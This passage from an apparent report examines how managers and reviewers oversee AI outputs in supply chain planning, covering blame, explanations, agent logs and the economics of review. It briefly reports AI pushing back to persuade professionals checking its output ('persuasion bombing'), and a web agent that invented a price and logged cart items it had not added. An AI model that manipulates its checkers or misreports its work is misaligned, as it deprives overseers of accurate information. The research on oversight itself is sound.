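The managers blamed people for overrides even though they knew that such overrides tended to serve the managers' interests, Kremer says in *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2024), the abstract for a seminar on what appears to be the same research. The task was a simple diagnostic decision. Gaskell's *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* reports that penalties were especially likely when an override ended badly.

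This can make a good planner's decisions worse. Suppose the system is right 60% of the time in a certain kind of case, and a planner who has spoken to the supplier is right 80% of the time. The manager cuts the planner's bonus by €50 when an override turns out wrong, but does nothing when the planner follows the system and the system is wrong. Each override costs the planner €10 on average (20% of €50), while following the system costs nothing. A planner who cares only about the bonus will follow the system, and the share of wrong decisions will double from 20% to 40%. In the experiment, the incentive to follow the system was stronger, because even successful overrides could reduce the bonus.

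The planner is already sceptical, so training them to be more sceptical would not help, even though this behaviour would look like automation bias from outside. The laboratory experiment shows that the incentive can work this way, but it cannot establish over-reliance on AI in "many organisations", which theHRDIRECTOR writes that it clearly shows. A company could look for the incentive in its own records by comparing how managers treat bad overrides and bad approvals.

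### Sharing the blame for a bad forecast

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch's *Managerial advice-taking* examines what reviewers do when an adviser can take the blame, whereas the bonus experiments concern people who judge a reviewer. The researchers recruited 225 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and kept the 143 who answered every comprehension question correctly. Each manager played the head of a business unit that makes walking aids and had to forecast the next year's sales. The researchers assigned each manager an adviser, described as either a human marketing expert or an AI, and the manager decided how far to adjust the adviser's forecast.

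All the advisers gave the same poor forecast, which was 70% of the previous year's sales plus 30% of the previous year's forecast. Sales were growing by about 5% a year, apart from random swings, so this forecast tended to be too low. Managers earned slightly more for an accurate forecast. If they missed by more than 10%, they had to write a justification of at least 200 characters, and the instructions warned that the board would question their competence. Some managers had a "blamable" adviser, meaning that they could avoid writing the justification by leaving the adviser's forecast unchanged.

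With advice from a human expert, managers adjusted the forecast by 5.05% on average when they could not shift the blame and by 2.76% when they could. Their average error was also higher when they could shift it (18.40%, compared with 16.98%), though a difference that size could easily be chance. With advice from an AI, they adjusted by 5.18% when they could not shift the blame and by 5.99% when they could, and their average error hardly changed.

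Managers therefore seemed more willing to shift blame to a person than to software, but the evidence for that contrast is weak. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and only 23 managers had a human expert they could blame. Among managers who had an AI adviser they could blame, those who felt more comfortable interacting with it adjusted its forecast less (by 4.48%, compared with 6.85% among the others). Aschauer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people will share responsibility with an AI they see as socially competent. If they are right, managers may share blame more readily with conversational AI than with a column of numbers on a planning screen, although they did not test a chatbot.

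The results of the two sets of experiments seem to conflict. People used the AI to protect themselves from blame in the bonus experiments but mostly did not in the forecasting experiment, even though the rules allowed it. The penalties may explain the difference, since a lower bonus is a greater loss than the nuisance of writing 200 characters. The forecasting managers also had to guess whether an imaginary board would accept "the AI said so", while the decision-makers in the bonus experiments faced managers who actually rewarded agreement.

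### Calling an AI an employee

Companies can also change who seems responsible by changing what they call the system. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. In the survey, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

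In the experiment that followed, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. HR managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budgets. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to be told that the documents came from an AI tool they had used, from an AI employee named ALEX-3 whom they supervised, or from a human employee named Alex. Every group received the same documents. Of the 857 people who finished, 813 passed an attention check and were included in the analysis.

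Across all 813, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared only among managers whose own organisations already list AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome in that subgroup | Drafts from an "AI tool" | Drafts from an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review when it could cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
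| Share of responsibility managers gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of responsibility managers gave the AI | 19% | about 27% |

The accuracy score, known as F1, fell by about 16%. It combines the share of real errors that a manager found with the share of the manager's flags that were correct, and both shares fell significantly. The paper's abstract describes this as a fall in errors caught, but the score also penalises false alarms.

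Requests for further review rose by 22 percentage points, or 44%. The experiment paid managers for requesting another review if they had found fewer than half the errors, and penalised them if they had found most of them. Someone who knows they have checked badly should ask for help, so a request is not always a way of avoiding work. In a company, though, a second review also costs money, and the second reviewer may assume that the first has already looked carefully. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles describes the managers as "kicking it down the road".

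Wiles and colleagues attribute the change to how managers think about responsibility. A person who uses a tool, such as a spreadsheet, regards the result as their own work, but a supervisor can regard an employee's mistake as the employee's. However, managers who believed that a person had written the drafts showed no similar fall in accuracy, which complicates this account. The researchers conclude that managers treat an "AI employee" differently from both a tool and a colleague.

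The finding needs caution because it depends on a small subgroup. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, as in the original survey, it had fewer than 200 people split among three versions of the story. Companies also did not adopt AI agents at random, and those that list them tend to be large and are more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues tested AI use, industry and company size as explanations, but none reproduced the pattern. The stories also differed in length of service as well as the label. Managers had only recently started using the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had worked for them for six months. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, so length of service alone probably does not explain the weaker checking.

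Some press coverage omits that the finding applies only to a subgroup. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that managers in the AI employee group found fewer errors, but omits that there was no significant effect across the whole sample. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass) states this limit correctly.

The experiment did not include planners, buyers or orders, but at least one logistics company has adopted the practice. A senior executive there told the researchers that its AI agent had a job description and performance targets "just like anyone else". The result probably carries over best to similar work, such as reading a drafted supplier assessment or a purchasing budget under time pressure. It is less informative about replenishment, because an order based on a false stock record looks normal until someone checks the shelf,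 while a budget error is visible on the page. Planners also review the same system's outputs for months, so its track record may come to matter more than what it is called.

Wiles recommends giving every AI agent a human owner who answers for its mistakes. That would settle who is responsible, but it might not make the owner check more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some professional pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, and this had no significant effect on errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

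The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected signals that had not been there. A buyer who ticks a box to confirm that the stock record matched the shelf may likewise be honestly mistaken. To find out whether reviewers check outputs, a company needs evidence other than their own accounts, such as a record of which screens they opened or whether they caught a few errors planted among the outputs.

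### Selective feedback

Even an attentive reviewer with no reason to fear blame can hold a false belief about a system for years, because they see the results of some decisions and not others. This is called selective feedback. For example, a buyer finds out whether a recommended new product would sell only if they accept the recommendation and stock it.

Suppose a product that succeeds earns €300 and one that fails loses €300. Stocking it makes sense if its chance of success is above 50%. The products the system recommends succeed 70% of the time, but the buyer does not know this. The buyer tries the first five, and only two succeed. About 16% of buyers would see two or fewer successes by chance. The buyer estimates the system's success rate at 40% and rejects everything it recommends from then on.

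Each rejection costs the company €120 on average (70% of €300 minus 30% of €300). No new results arrive, so the estimate stays at 40% and the buyer's undeserved distrust lasts. Undeserved trust would not last in this example. If the system were poor and the first five products happened to do well, the buyer would keep accepting recommendations, see more failures and eventually correct the mistake.

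Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan analysed a more general version in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023). In their mathematical model, a person supervises a machine that repeatedly recommends whether to act, for example by performing a biopsy. The person tries to make the best choice in each case, but learns whether the machine was right only if they act. Without a biopsy, nobody finds out whether the patient had the disease.

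In the model, the person can hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely, or can wrongly conclude that the machine is better. Excessive trust can persist when the evidence that would correct it depends on actions nobody took. If an overly cautious system advises against stocking good products, a buyer who agrees will never see the sales the company lost.

ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) explains that people may keep overriding a better machine without any inherent mistrust of machines. They may be reasoning sensibly from the few results they have seen. If so, a manager who sees a high rate of overrides would do better to show them results they have missed than to tell them to trust the system more.

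Judges have a similar gap in their evidence, because they cannot observe how a defendant they jailed before trial would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* uses statistical methods to account for these missing outcomes in bail decisions. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm. The study did not test whether missing feedback caused the bad overrides, but it shows that experienced professionals can keep making them.

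The problem is smaller for demand forecasts, which planners can usually compare with later sales. It is larger for new products and largest for suppliers. A buyer who rejects a supplier because of a high risk score will probably never learn whether that supplier would have delivered on time. A company can recover some of the missing evidence by trying a random sample of rejected recommendations, as the car parts retailer did. This is reasonable for a slow-selling brake pad, but not for a supplier that a reviewer suspects of using forced labour.

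Companies can also show people how good their own decisions have been. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports an online hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) in which many managers were overconfident about their choices. When the researchers told managers how well they had performed, the share who handed the decision to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%.

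## Do explanations help a user check an output?

Dargnies and colleagues told managers how well they had performed. Such feedback may improve later decisions, but a planner also needs a way to judge the current order before approving it. Planning software often provides an explanation for this purpose. An explanation helps the planner check the order if it includes something they can compare with what they know or can find out. If it only makes the output sound sensible, the planner may become more confident without having checked anything.

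### What different explanations can reveal

| What the user sees | An error it can reveal | An error it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The record shows 50 units, but the planner has just walked past a nearly empty shelf | A supplier's strike that is not in any database |
| Factors behind a forecast | The system added 25 units for a promotion that marketing has cancelled | The promotion is going ahead but usually adds 60 units |
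| Binding constraint | Production stops at 800 units because of an out-of-date machine limit | The plan overfills the cold store because nobody entered its capacity |
| What-if comparison | Removing a major supplier leaves the plan unchanged, so the change probably never reached the calculation | Both plans use the same wrong delivery time |
| Confidence range | The range runs from 20 to 300 units, so the forecast of 120 means little | Demand has become more erratic since the sales behind the range |
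| Log of an agent's steps | The agent took a price from an expired catalogue | A cheaper supplier that the agent never looked up |

Explanations of a forecast often present its factors as a sum, such as 100 units of ordinary sales, plus 25 for a promotion, minus 5 for rain, for a total of 120. The sum describes how the model reached its forecast. A planner can use it to spot a factor that should not be there, but needs other evidence to tell whether 25 units is the right amount for the promotion.

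Optimisation software searches for the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints, such as a machine's capacity. A constraint is binding when the plan reaches its limit, so that loosening it could make the plan cheaper. If nobody entered a constraint, it can't appear in the list of binding constraints, and the list will look complete without it.

An 80% confidence range should contain actual sales about eight times in ten. Checking this requires many forecasts. If sales fall inside only 60 of 100 ranges, for example, the ranges are too narrow. The check is therefore more useful to a manager or developer reviewing many past forecasts than to a planner with one order to approve.

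A what-if explanation repeats the calculation with one thing changed. In an experiment on loan decisions, Cau (2025) found that what-if explanations were harder to understand than other explanations, but participants' overall accuracy was higher with them.

### Asking questions about a plan in plain language

At Microsoft, optimisation software decides which servers go to which data centre and when, and planners check that its plans meet business needs. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) reports that answering a planner's what-if question usually took more than three operators and an on-call engineer. Li and colleagues built OptiGuide, which lets planners type the question instead. *How Generative AI Improves Supply Chain Management*, by Menache, Pathuri and colleagues, later presented the approach to business readers.

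In OptiGuide, the language model translates the planner's question into computer code. A solver (a program that finds the cheapest plan within the constraints), rather than the language model, computes the answer. The language model then puts the result into words.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a coffee company that has three suppliers, two roasteries and three shops. If x(s,r) is the quantity that roastery r buys from supplier s, and C(s) is the most that supplier s can deliver, one set of constraints is

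x(s,1) + x(s,2) ≤ C(s) for every supplier s

Other constraints require each roastery to send out as much coffee as it takes in, and each shop to receive enough of each roast. The solver minimises the total cost of buying, roasting and shipping. When a planner asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2, the language model adds one line:

x(1,2) = 0

The solver runs again, and the planner sees the new plan and its cost beside the old one. The company can keep its data in its own database and solver, because the language model needs only the question, some worked examples and a description of the available functions. A wrong answer does not change the real plan by itself, but a planner may act on it.

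A language model can mistranslate a planner's question even when the solver works perfectly. A planner who asks whether a delivery can arrive "fifteen days earlier" may mean fifteen days before today, before the planned date or before the deadline. The model may pick the wrong meaning and answer a different question.

Code can also run without an error and still be wrong. OptiGuide has a safeguard that catches invalid code and requests a new version, but Li and colleagues still saw undetected mistakes, some caused by mismatched names. If the database has an entry for "roastery2" and the code searches for "Roastery 2", it may not find the route and so not add the ban. The solver would then return the old plan, and the planner would be told that the ban adds no cost. The planner can catch this by checking that the quantity on the banned route is zero in the new plan.

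A dropped constraint is harder to notice because it makes the plan look better. Suppose a roastery needs 150 units. Supplier A charges $4 a unit but can deliver only 100, and supplier B charges $6. The cheapest workable plan is to buy 100 units from A and 50 from B, for $700. If the language model leaves out A's limit, the solver will recommend buying all 150 from A for $600. The solver's answer is correct for the problem it was given, but the plan cannot work, and only someone who knows A's limit or reads the full list of constraints will see why.

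This risk is greater when the language model writes the whole mathematical model than when it adds one line to a model that engineers have already tested. *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* warns that even advanced language models occasionally omit a key constraint and can give different outputs for the same input. In 2025, Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues wrote in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* that the technology could model simple supply chains but could not yet reliably model complex industrial ones. They also lacked tools to validate a complete model written by a language model.

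Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide on five problems, including the coffee company and a staff assignment problem. They grouped closely related questions into sets, usually of 10 to 30, and counted a set as passed only if every answer was right. OptiGuide, using OpenAI's GPT-4, passed 93% of the sets when its instructions included worked examples of the same kind of question as those being tested. When the examples were of other kinds of question, it passed 84% with ten examples and 66% with one.

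Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that the system was about 90% accurate in everyday use at Microsoft and saved planners an estimated 23% of the time they spent investigating these plans. A related tool that explains changes in forecast demand cut about a week's work to minutes. At 90% accuracy, a planner who asks 20 questions a week will get about two wrong answers, written as fluently as the rest. Newer models probably make fewer coding mistakes than GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but the planner will still need to clarify ambiguous words such as "earlier".

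Asking the language model whether it is sure is a poor way for a planner to check a doubtful answer, and the solver's own figures are better evidence. Harvard D3, a research institute, points to work on "persuasion bombing", in which AI responded to professionals' attempts to validate its output by pushing back and trying to persuade them.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Reviewers often accept wrong outputs because checking takes effort, and this is one source of automation bias. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 participants and found that overreliance depended on how difficult the task and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. They suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations did not make checking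 much easier. If a forecast screen links "+25 for promotion" to the marketing calendar, a planner can check that factor in seconds, but a paragraph about seasonal patterns may not save them any work.

A study by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) supports this account. Manufacturing workers inspected products with AI support, and their median error rate was five times lower with visual explanations than with an AI that gave none. However, a worker can check a suspect part of a product by looking at it, which a planner cannot do with next month's demand.

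*Beyond the Black Box*, by Boyacı and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to analyse how a person with limited attention trades off accuracy and effort when using an imperfect machine's recommendations. In the model, a low level of explanation saves effort but changes neither accuracy nor reliance. A higher level improves accuracy because the person accepts fewer wrong recommendations, although they also reject more right ones. It can also demand more effort when the person is short of time, faces a complex task and doubts the machine. A planner clearing 200 exceptions before noon is in roughly that position. The paper does not test these theoretical predictions on planners.

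### Experiments on forecasts and stock

Few experiments on explanations have used working planners or buyers, so the closest evidence comes from forecasting tasks with other participants. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked participants to predict demand for 20 products online. Participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, which increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, cut prediction error by 25%.

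A list of inputs helps because users can see whether the algorithm already includes what they know. A planner who knows a heatwave is coming should raise the forecast for cold drinks if the algorithm doesn't use weather data. If it already uses the weather forecast, raising the drinks forecast would count the heatwave twice. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, and error fell by 34%.

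Giving users more control over the explanation may undo the benefit. Feddersen (2024) tested three designs of forecasting software based on a method that splits a forecast into components. Showing users the components reduced harmful changes to the forecast. When users could edit the components, their changes varied widely and did the most damage overall. Users were most satisfied with the design that showed no components, so a company that chose its software based on planners' preferences could have picked the wrong design.

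The strongest evidence from working planners comes from Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two systems there. Half the decisions came with advice from a simple weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, and the other half with advice from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales, promotions and holidays and was much harder to follow (Brown, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*).

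Allocators accepted the simple system's advice less often. Where the two systems were about equally good, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue. The researchers call the cause overconfident troubleshooting. Because allocators could see the rule, they made up explanations for surprising numbers and then adjusted them. For example, an allocator might blame a low figure on one snowy week and send extra stock that the store did not need.

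The experiment compared two different algorithms, not the same algorithm with and without an explanation. Allocators also knew that respected coworkers had helped develop and test the machine learning model, and DeStefano and colleagues think this made the allocators more willing to accept it. The result therefore shows that a readable system can lead to bad overrides, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from readability.

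Other research found explanations can make people less overconfident. In experiments by von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), AI explanations helped people judge their own ability and delegate decisions more effectively, mainly when the explanations showed that the AI's reasoning differed from theirs. The rule at Tapestry may have had the opposite effect because a three-week average is close to what an allocator might calculate anyway.

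### When an explanation is only persuasive

Language models can write a plausible paragraph in support of almost any forecast. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of people screening entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social projects. AI recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made them follow the advice more often but did not improve their decisions, because they were less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong.

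*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues from earlier experiments that users may treat the presence of an explanation as evidence that the AI is competent, without judging what the explanation says. But explanations made no significant difference to trust in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study of AI-written plans outside supply chains. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users do some of the work, such as explaining why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it. A buyer might have to name an error that would make an order a mistake, such as an incorrect stock count, and then check for it.

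### Reading an agent's log

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it reports a result, and the usual way to let users check its work is to show them a log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked for a large technology company and used an agent that browses the web. None of the tasks came from supply chain planning, but several involved finding prices or filling a shopping cart, which buyers also do.

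In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could step in. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated one. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

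A buyer who checks an agent's purchase order only against the agent's log could make the same mistake. The supplier's confirmation, or the order in the purchasing system, is separate evidence of what the agent did.

The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished work. Participants had to judge whether the agent's answer was right.

| Summary | Correct verdicts when the answer was wrong | Correct verdicts overall | Average time |
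|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the steps | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Short text with linked evidence | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. The checklist listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and what the agent had assumed. For a purchase order, it might include "delivery before 12 May" as a requirement and "price excludes freight" as an assumption. But each summary came with different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were.

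The third study compared the ordinary log with a new design that linked a checklist to the full log, using 12 new participants and answers from a newer model. Participants gave the right verdict 77% of the time with the new design and 73% with the old one, a difference of two verdicts out of 48. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer took them about 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the old one.

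Judging by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design. The new design helped them reject fewer correct answers but did not help them catch more errors. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed, because a requirement received a tick whenever the agent recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong. A company that judged the new design by speed and confidence would have thought it a clear success. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of these effects is very uncertain.

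### More scenarios than a planner can check

Explanations are also becoming more common in planners' everyday work. The case study *Augmentation or overwhelm?* (Shurrab and Jonsson, 2026), from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and Ajman University in the United Arab Emirates, compared planning job specifications at four companies that use or are building generative AI with those at eight that do neither. Shurrab and Jonsson also interviewed four senior supply chain leaders, at Amazon, Tesla, Colgate-Palmolive and GKN Automotive. The study describes how the work is changing but did not measure how accurately planners check outputs.

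Planners at Colgate-Palmolive receive forecasts with an AI-written narrative that explains a promotion's expected effect based on past results, competitors' activity and marketing support. The narrative resembles the written explanations in the MIT Solve study, but planners can check it if it links to the figures behind it. Shurrab and Jonsson note that generative AI does not inherently account for limits such as tooling capacity, so planners have to check its output against them.

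The Amazon manager said that planners can now make "million-dollar inventory decisions on their own", where they previously needed senior approval. An analysis that used to take six to eight hours now takes five minutes, and a planner who once compared three scenarios for a big event may now receive 300. Reading all 300 at two minutes each would take ten hours, longer than the original analysis. The scenarios come with probability weights that could help the planner choose which to read, but the AI assigns those weights itself.

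## How should a manager decide which outputs people check?

People can't check all of the 300 scenarios a planner receives or the thousands of orders a buyer's system proposes each day, so the supply chain manager has to decide which outputs are worth a person's time. Reviewers cost money and catch some errors, but the studies of overrides found that they also turn some good outputs into bad ones. A manager can compare these effects by expressing each in euros.

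### What one review is worth

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong and d the chance that a reviewer catches and corrects the error, which saves the company a loss of L. When the output is right, the reviewer wrongly changes it with probability f, and this does harm worth H. The reviewer's time costs c. On average, one review is worth

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·H − c

For example, a reviewer of purchase orders might catch 60% of errors, saving €4,000 each time, but also spoil 5% of good orders, at a cost of €300 each. Each review costs €12 in staff time. The table shows the result for two error rates.

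| | 2% of orders wrong | 0.2% of orders wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | €48.00 | €4.80 |
| Harm to good orders | −€14.70 | −€14.97 |
| Staff time | −€12.00 | −€12.00 |
| Value of one review | +€21.30 | −€22.17 |

With these figures, review breaks even when about 1.1% of orders are wrong. At an error rate of 0.2%, even free review would lose about €10 an order, because reviewers do three times as much damage by changing good orders as they prevent by correcting bad ones. The company would have to reduce f, for example by letting reviewers change an order only when they can name a fact the system lacks. Cheaper staff or faster screens would not solve the problem.

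The catch rate matters just as much. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer has to catch at least a third of the errors for the review to pay, and some reviewers may fall well short of that. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) estimated a catch rate of 9% for one clinician who read chest X-rays with AI support. An order reviewer with that catch rate would lose the company about €19 per review. But the estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a difference of one case. The AI alone fully matched the experts' diagnosis in 14 of 38 cases, and the clinician with AI did so in 15.

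A manager can estimate p by having someone thoroughly check a random sample of outputs. If a sample of 270 orders contains no errors, the manager can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below the 1.1% break-even point. The company still has to pay for any review the law requires, even if it costs more than it saves.

### Stakes, uncertainty and reversibility

Review breaks even when each error caught saves about €22,500 at an error rate of 0.2%, or about €2,200 at a rate of 2%. Both figures assume that a wrong change still costs €300, though it would probably cost more on a large order. The size of an order is also a poor guide to how much an error could cost, as the earlier example of the false stock record showed.

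An average error rate can hide which outputs most need checking. For example, 200 out of 1,000 orders might be for new products, with an error rate of 2%, compared with 0.2% for the other 800. The company would lose about €13,500 if people reviewed all 1,000 orders, but gain about €4,300 if they reviewed only the new-product orders.

Software can often do this sorting. Suppose an automatic screen costs €0.20 per order and flags a tenth of all orders, which contain 80% of the errors. If 0.2% of all orders are wrong, 1.6% of the flagged ones are, and a human review of a flagged order gains about €12 on average. After paying for the screen, the company gains almost €1 per order received. Reviewing every order would lose €22 per order. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for companies that pay AI providers, with a cheap first check and a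 detailed evaluation only where needed.

SupplyChainBrain's *How Supply Chains Can Responsibly Implement Agentic AI at Scale*, by an executive at the technology firm Altimetrik, recommends two such screens. One flags outputs outside an expected range, such as a delivery route with too many stops. The other runs a second model on the same data and raises an alert when the two results differ widely. Neither would have caught the false stock record, because an order for 120 units was well within the normal range and a second model using the same wrong record would have produced a similar result. A screen needs different information, such as the day's sales, to catch that kind of error.

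L, the extra loss from finding an error late instead of now, depends on how easily the company can reverse the decision. If it can cancel an order free of charge for a day, and an automatic check finds half of the wrong orders in that time, a human review beforehand saves only €2,000 per error on average. At a 2% error rate, the review then loses about €3 instead of gaining €21. A payment to a fraudulent supplier may be impossible to recover, so checking it afterwards is much less useful.

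The manager can also change what reviewers have to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends dividing work into tasks small enough for someone to verify each result. For example, a buyer can't easily tell whether an AI agent did a good job when told to "reduce packaging costs", but can check three carton quotes from the agent against the suppliers' own documents.

### Matching exceptions to staff time

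A rule that picks the right exceptions can still fail if it picks too many. At €48 an hour, a 15-minute review costs €12, and a buyer with five hours a day for exceptions can check 20 orders properly. If the rule sends 60, the buyer has five minutes for each. The cost per review falls to €4, but the catch rate may fall too, say from 60% to 25%. At a 2% error rate, the 60 hurried reviews would gain the company €78 in total, while 20 careful ones would gain €426, even with the other 40 orders unchecked.

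The manager should therefore choose a rule that fits the hours reviewers have available. A fixed limit, such as checking every order above €10,000, gives reviewers few orders in a quiet week and far too many before a holiday. Ranking outputs by the value of reviewing them and sending people the top 20 keeps the workload steady. When time is short, the manager should rank by gain per minute, because three five-minute reviews worth €10 each are better than one 15-minute review worth €21. If many worthwhile reviews remain undone on busy days, the company has a good reason to add reviewers.

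Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight to people only if they also have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Authority also affects whether a check is worth its cost. If a buyer spots a bad order but can't stop it, the company pays for the review and still takes the loss.

### Why oversight can cost more as errors become rarer

The calculations so far assume that a buyer given 15 minutes for a check spends them checking. When almost every output is right, a buyer could approve everything without reading it and seldom be wrong. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI becomes more reliable, a company has to pay more to keep people vigilant. The company may then rationally delay adopting better AI, do without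 oversight or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

In the simplest version, the company cannot see whether the reviewer checks an order, and it pays a bonus B for each error caught. Checking costs the reviewer c in effort and earns p·d·B on average, so it is worthwhile only if

B ≥ c / (p·d)

With the earlier figures, the bonus must be at least €1,000 when 2% of orders are wrong and at least €10,000 when 0.2% are. The larger bonus is more than twice the loss it helps prevent.

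A higher bonus need not raise the wage bill. At a 0.2% error rate, the reviewer would earn the €10,000 bonus about once in 833 reviews, so the company would still pay an average of €12 a review. The wage bill does grow if the company instead rewards every correct final output, whether the AI or the reviewer made it correct. A reviewer who approves everything already earns this reward at least 98% of the time. The reward needed to make checking worthwhile is still €1,000 at a 2% error rate and €10,000 at 0.2%, but the company now pays it on nearly every order, so the average cost per order is about €992 and €9,992, respectively.

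This second rule is closer to Bastani and Cachon's result as *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) describes it. Yin, Su and Li treat the result as a special case of their own theorem, in which expected pay must be at least a constant divided by p. In the theorem, the company cannot observe effort, and pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct output. Pay also cannot fall below zero, so the company cannot fine someone €10,000 for missing an error. The reviewer knows the error rate, is indifferent to risk, and cares only about pay and effort.

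Yin and colleagues also prove a weaker result for every payment rule based only on accuracy. The minimum expected pay for a reviewer indifferent to risk grows with the logarithm of 1/p. It rises by about 60% when the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, compared with a tenfold rise under the straight-line rule.

The proof also requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. A manager who knows the rate can use a cheaper rule. At 0.2%, for example, the company could offer the reviewer a bonus for each batch in which all 500 orders turn out to be right. The chance of that is about 37% if the reviewer checks nothing and 67% if the reviewer checks everything. A bonus of about €19,800 would make checking worthwhile and cost the company about €27 an order, far less than €9,992. But a careful reviewer would still miss the bonus a third of the time through bad luck, and the company would have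 to find out whether every order was right.

The paradox is therefore most severe when a company sees only whether final outputs are correct. If its software keeps the system's original outputs, it can pay for corrections instead. Reviewers may then change good orders in the hope of a bonus, so someone must confirm that the original was wrong. A buyer who checks 20 orders a day would also earn the €10,000 bonus only about once every two months, and many people would prefer a smaller but steadier income.

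These results are theoretical and assume that people respond only to money. Most planners earn a salary and may check carefully out of professional pride, although Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that errors become rarer. In its model, AI makes careful work easier but adequate work easier still. Suppose careful work takes an employee 10 units of effort and always succeeds, while adequate work takes 6 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the company pays only for success, it has to pay at least 20, in the same units, to make the extra care worthwhile (the 4 extra units of effort divided by the 20-percentage-point difference in success). If AI cuts the effort to 8 and 2, the minimum rises to 30. A company may then prefer to offer a lower wage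 for less careful work, even when the careful job would create more value in total. This could happen to a buyer's job if software writes a plausible supplier assessment in seconds but checking its facts still takes an hour.

### Planted errors, audits and pay for checking

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors among the real outputs. In a small share of cases, r, the company deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong output for which it already knows the right answer. If reviewers earn the same bonus for planted and real errors, the minimum bonus becomes

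B ≥ c / [(r + (1 − r)·p)·d]

If a manager plants errors in 5% of items and the real error rate is 0.2%, the bonus falls from €10,000 to about €385. Reviewers would earn it about once in 32 reviews, which is every day or two for a buyer who checks 20 orders a day. In the version Yin and colleagues analyse, only planted errors earn a bonus, which would be €400 in this example no matter how accurate the AI became.

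Planted errors also show the manager how many errors reviewers catch, which is otherwise hard to measure. But they encourage only the checks that would reveal them. If every planted error is a mistake in arithmetic, reviewers will check the arithmetic but not the stock on the shelf. To encourage shelf checks, the company could show a stock figure of 90 for a product that staff have just counted at 50. It must also make sure a planted order never reaches a supplier.

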